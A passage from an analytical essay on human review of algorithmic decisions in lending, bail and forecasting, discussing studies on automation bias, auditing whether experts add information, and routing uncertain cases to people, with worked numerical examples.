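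*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), an interview with the researcher Tian Lu, describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. This supports Article 14's emphasis on automation bias, at least for officers who tend to accept the recommendations. Officers who already override them too often would need different advice.

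In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI system alone with advice on which a banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and it made customers more likely to follow it, especially for riskier investments. The researchers attribute this mainly to the appeal of having a person involved, since customers did not seem to believe the advice was better.

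Customers gained in this experiment because the advice was good. The same effect would make bad advice more dangerous. Green has a similar worry, that a reviewer's presence makes a system seem more credible than it is.

### Judges who override, and analysts who contribute

In a study of American bail courts, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and appeared more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events.

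If a court abolished overrides because of the average result across all judges, it would lose what the best tenth know. It could instead let only judges with a good record override, or show the others how their overrides had turned out. Either would require the kind of tracking that the 2011 banking guidance recommended.

People can also contribute without having the final say. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst that reads company reports, industry trends and economic indicators and predicts share returns. It beat most human analysts, and its advantage was greatest where there was a large amount of public information. People did better where institutional knowledge mattered, as with companies in financial distress or those whose value lies in intangible assets such as patents and brands.

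Combining human and machine forecasts added significant value and substantially reduced extreme errors. According to the ABFER discussion, the machine made the final forecast, with the human forecasts as one of its inputs. By contrast, in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person decided after seeing the AI's output.

Like Nexus, a machine that sets how much weight analysts get learns that weight from past forecasts. When conditions change, as in the first week of a war, it will probably give analysts too little weight.

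### What the successful reviewers had

In most successful cases, people had information that the model did not have. Call screeners had heard the caller, lenders dealt with their customers, and loan officers had asked about the lawsuit. The bird experiment is an exception, because participants and the AI looked at the same photographs and the participants were better at recognizing birds. A reviewer with neither extra facts nor greater skill can only add noise, as the people judging hotel reviews did.

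Reviewers also need time to use what they know. An officer who must approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, enough to read a score but not to call an employer. A bank could meet the literal requirements of Article 14 by giving that officer training and an override button, without allowing more time. The experiments give little direct evidence on how much time is enough, because few researchers have varied it in real workplaces.

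Feedback probably matters too. Lenders who decide every month about the same customers soon find out who pays late. But a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have come back to court, so the judge can't tell if overriding the model was needlessly harsh. None of the studies above varied only how much feedback reviewers received, so their results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

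Reviewers who have facts, time and feedback still may not help if they gain from a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues found that conflicts of interest reduced what loan officers added. An officer who earns a commission on each loan has a reason to find favorable soft information about every applicant.

### Testing whether an expert adds information

An organisation can check whether its experts have information that its model lacks. Alur and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a way to do this without anyone having to say what the information is. Their test checks whether the expert's judgement still predicts the outcome among cases that the model cannot distinguish.

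Suppose two past applicants to a bank had the same income, debts and payment history. Any model that uses only those inputs must give both the same chance of default. A loan officer rated one safe and the other risky, and the one rated risky defaulted. This could be luck, because an officer who knew nothing beyond the inputs would have been just as likely to give the opposite ratings.

The bank therefore collects many such pairs and calculates the officer's total error. It then tosses a coin for each pair, swaps the officer's two ratings if the coin shows heads, and calculates the error again. After repeating this many times, it works out

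$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled versions with an error as low as the real one}}{1 + \text{number of shuffled versions}}$$

A small p-value means the officer's real ratings fitted the outcomes better than almost all shuffled versions did, so the officer must have used information outside the model's inputs.

A pair is informative only if one borrower defaulted, the other did not, and the officer rated them differently. If there are 20 such pairs, an officer who was guessing would pick the right borrower in at least 15 of them only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is good evidence of extra knowledge. Guessing would produce a score of at least 12 about 25% of the time, so the bank could conclude very little from a score of 12.

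Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with internal bleeding. The doctors' decisions contained information that a standard scoring tool lacked, even though the tool was arguably more accurate overall. This result is a reason to look for a way to add the doctors' knowledge to the tool's score, whereas a comparison of average accuracy, like those in the hotel-review experiment, would have favored using the tool alone.

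It has practical limits. Exact matches are rare when a model has many inputs, and if the pairs are only similar, an officer may look well informed just by reacting to small differences in those inputs. The bank also needs to know both outcomes, but it never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Angelova and colleagues had to develop new methods to handle a similar gap in the bail data. An expert's decision can also change the outcome, as when admission to hospital prevents the death that the doctor feared.

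It is also hard for a company to test whether its staff can spot the effects of a new war, because the test needs many past pairs and a new war has none. An officer may pass because they judge family support well, yet know nothing useful about oil prices.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

If experts add information in some cases and noise in others, an organisation would like to send them only the first kind. In a method called learning to defer, the software learns from past cases when to decide by itself and when to pass the decision to a person, taking into account how accurate each is likely to be. For a case with inputs x, it defers when

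$$P(\text{person right} \mid x) - P(\text{model right} \mid x) > c$$

where c is the cost of the person's time, expressed as the gain in accuracy that would justify it.

Suppose a credit model has high confidence in its predictions for 70% of applications. It is right on 95% of those but only 60% of the rest, while loan officers are right on 80% of the first group and 75% of the second.

| Who decides | Applications decided correctly |
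|---|---|
| Officers decide everything | 78.5% |
| Model decides everything | 84.5% |
| Model decides the sure cases, officers the rest | 89.0% |

Splitting the applications between the officers and the model beats relying on either alone. It also gives the officers more time for each application, because they read only 30% of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of medical diagnosis in which a similar split beat both the people and the machine. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that human judgement could improve a model's reading of X-rays for nearly 30% of patients, and that these patients could be identified in advance.

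The division does not always work. Another study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that people and software made systematically different predictions about reoffending, but the researchers could not use the differences to improve accuracy. The hybrid forecasting tournament had a similar result for political events.

Missed context creates a more serious problem, because the software estimates both probabilities from past cases with the same inputs. For example, a small exporter with an excellent payment history might apply for a loan the day after the country that buys most of its goods announces a tariff. None of the inputs has changed, so the model still estimates a 95% chance that the exporter will repay, and the software approves the loan. An officer who has read about the tariff never sees the application. If officers reviewed every application, that officer would at least have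 a chance to stop the loan.

Unusual inputs can make a model more confident still. Many credit models are logistic, which means that they turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Take an invented one with a single input, a shop's weekly turnover T in thousands of euros:

$$P(\text{repays}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T-50)/10}}$$

The formula gives a shop with a turnover of 60 a 73% chance of repaying, and one with a turnover of 100, the highest on record, a 99.3% chance. When a lockdown begins, customers stockpile, and a grocer's turnover reaches 200 for a few weeks. The formula gives this grocer a chance of more than 99.9999%, even though the model's data include no such shop and the spike is weak evidence of next year's sales. Software that sends the least confident predictions to a person first would send this application last.

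A separate check for inputs outside the recorded range would flag the grocer's application but not the exporter's. Someone who knows about the tariff has to set the system to send all exporters' applications to an officer until further notice. This takes much less work than reading every file, but it works only if someone is assigned to watch the news and has the authority to change the routing.

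The bank can also send officers a random sample of the applications that the model is sure about. If a tariff affects 40 of these applications and officers see 5% of the total, the chance that they see at least one of the 40 is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Officers will mostly find nothing wrong in the sample, so they may start approving applications without reading them. The bank could guard against that by mixing in a few old applications whose outcome it already knows, which would also let it regularly measure how many errors its reviewers catch.
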